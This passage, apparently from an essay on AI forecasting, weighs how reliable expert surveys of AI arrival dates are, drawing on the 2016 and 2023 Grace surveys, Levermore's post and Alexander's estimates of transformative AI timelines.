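One result from 2023 is some evidence against this view. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they joined it, and extrapolated from that pace. The median projection was 19 years, not far from the 24 years that respondents gave when asked directly about high-level machine intelligence. If respondents had answered the direct question with a number that only sounded right, there would be less reason to expect the two figures to be similar. The comparison is imperfect, though, because reaching human level in one area is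 easier than reaching it in all of them.

Levermore thinks the 2016 forecasts should move readers slightly towards the experts' dates for tasks not yet achieved, and away from estimates more than 1.5 times closer or further away. He adds that accuracy over five years may be a poor guide to accuracy over several decades, and that he found no evidence either way. His post predates Alexander's analysis of the 2022 survey, and the simple ten-year rule above weakens his case further.

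Grace and colleagues also caution that subject experts often forecast poorly, and that the survey's respondents disagreed so widely that many must be far from the truth. An average of many noisy guesses can still be accurate, but they point out that averaging doesn't remove the effects of how questions are worded.

Alexander doesn't conclude that the long forecasts are worthless. In 2023 he considered several methods together and estimated that transformative AI was 10 to 40 years away, though it could arrive sooner or later than that. The dates under discussion have since moved earlier, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a range from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

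He also warned against treating doubts about a forecast as evidence that the event will come later, or sooner, than predicted. The mathematics results are a reason to think the 2023 respondents' forecast for high-level machine intelligence was too late. But that forecast covers every task people do, including physical ones, and the 2016 respondents were too optimistic about folding laundry and Angry Birds.
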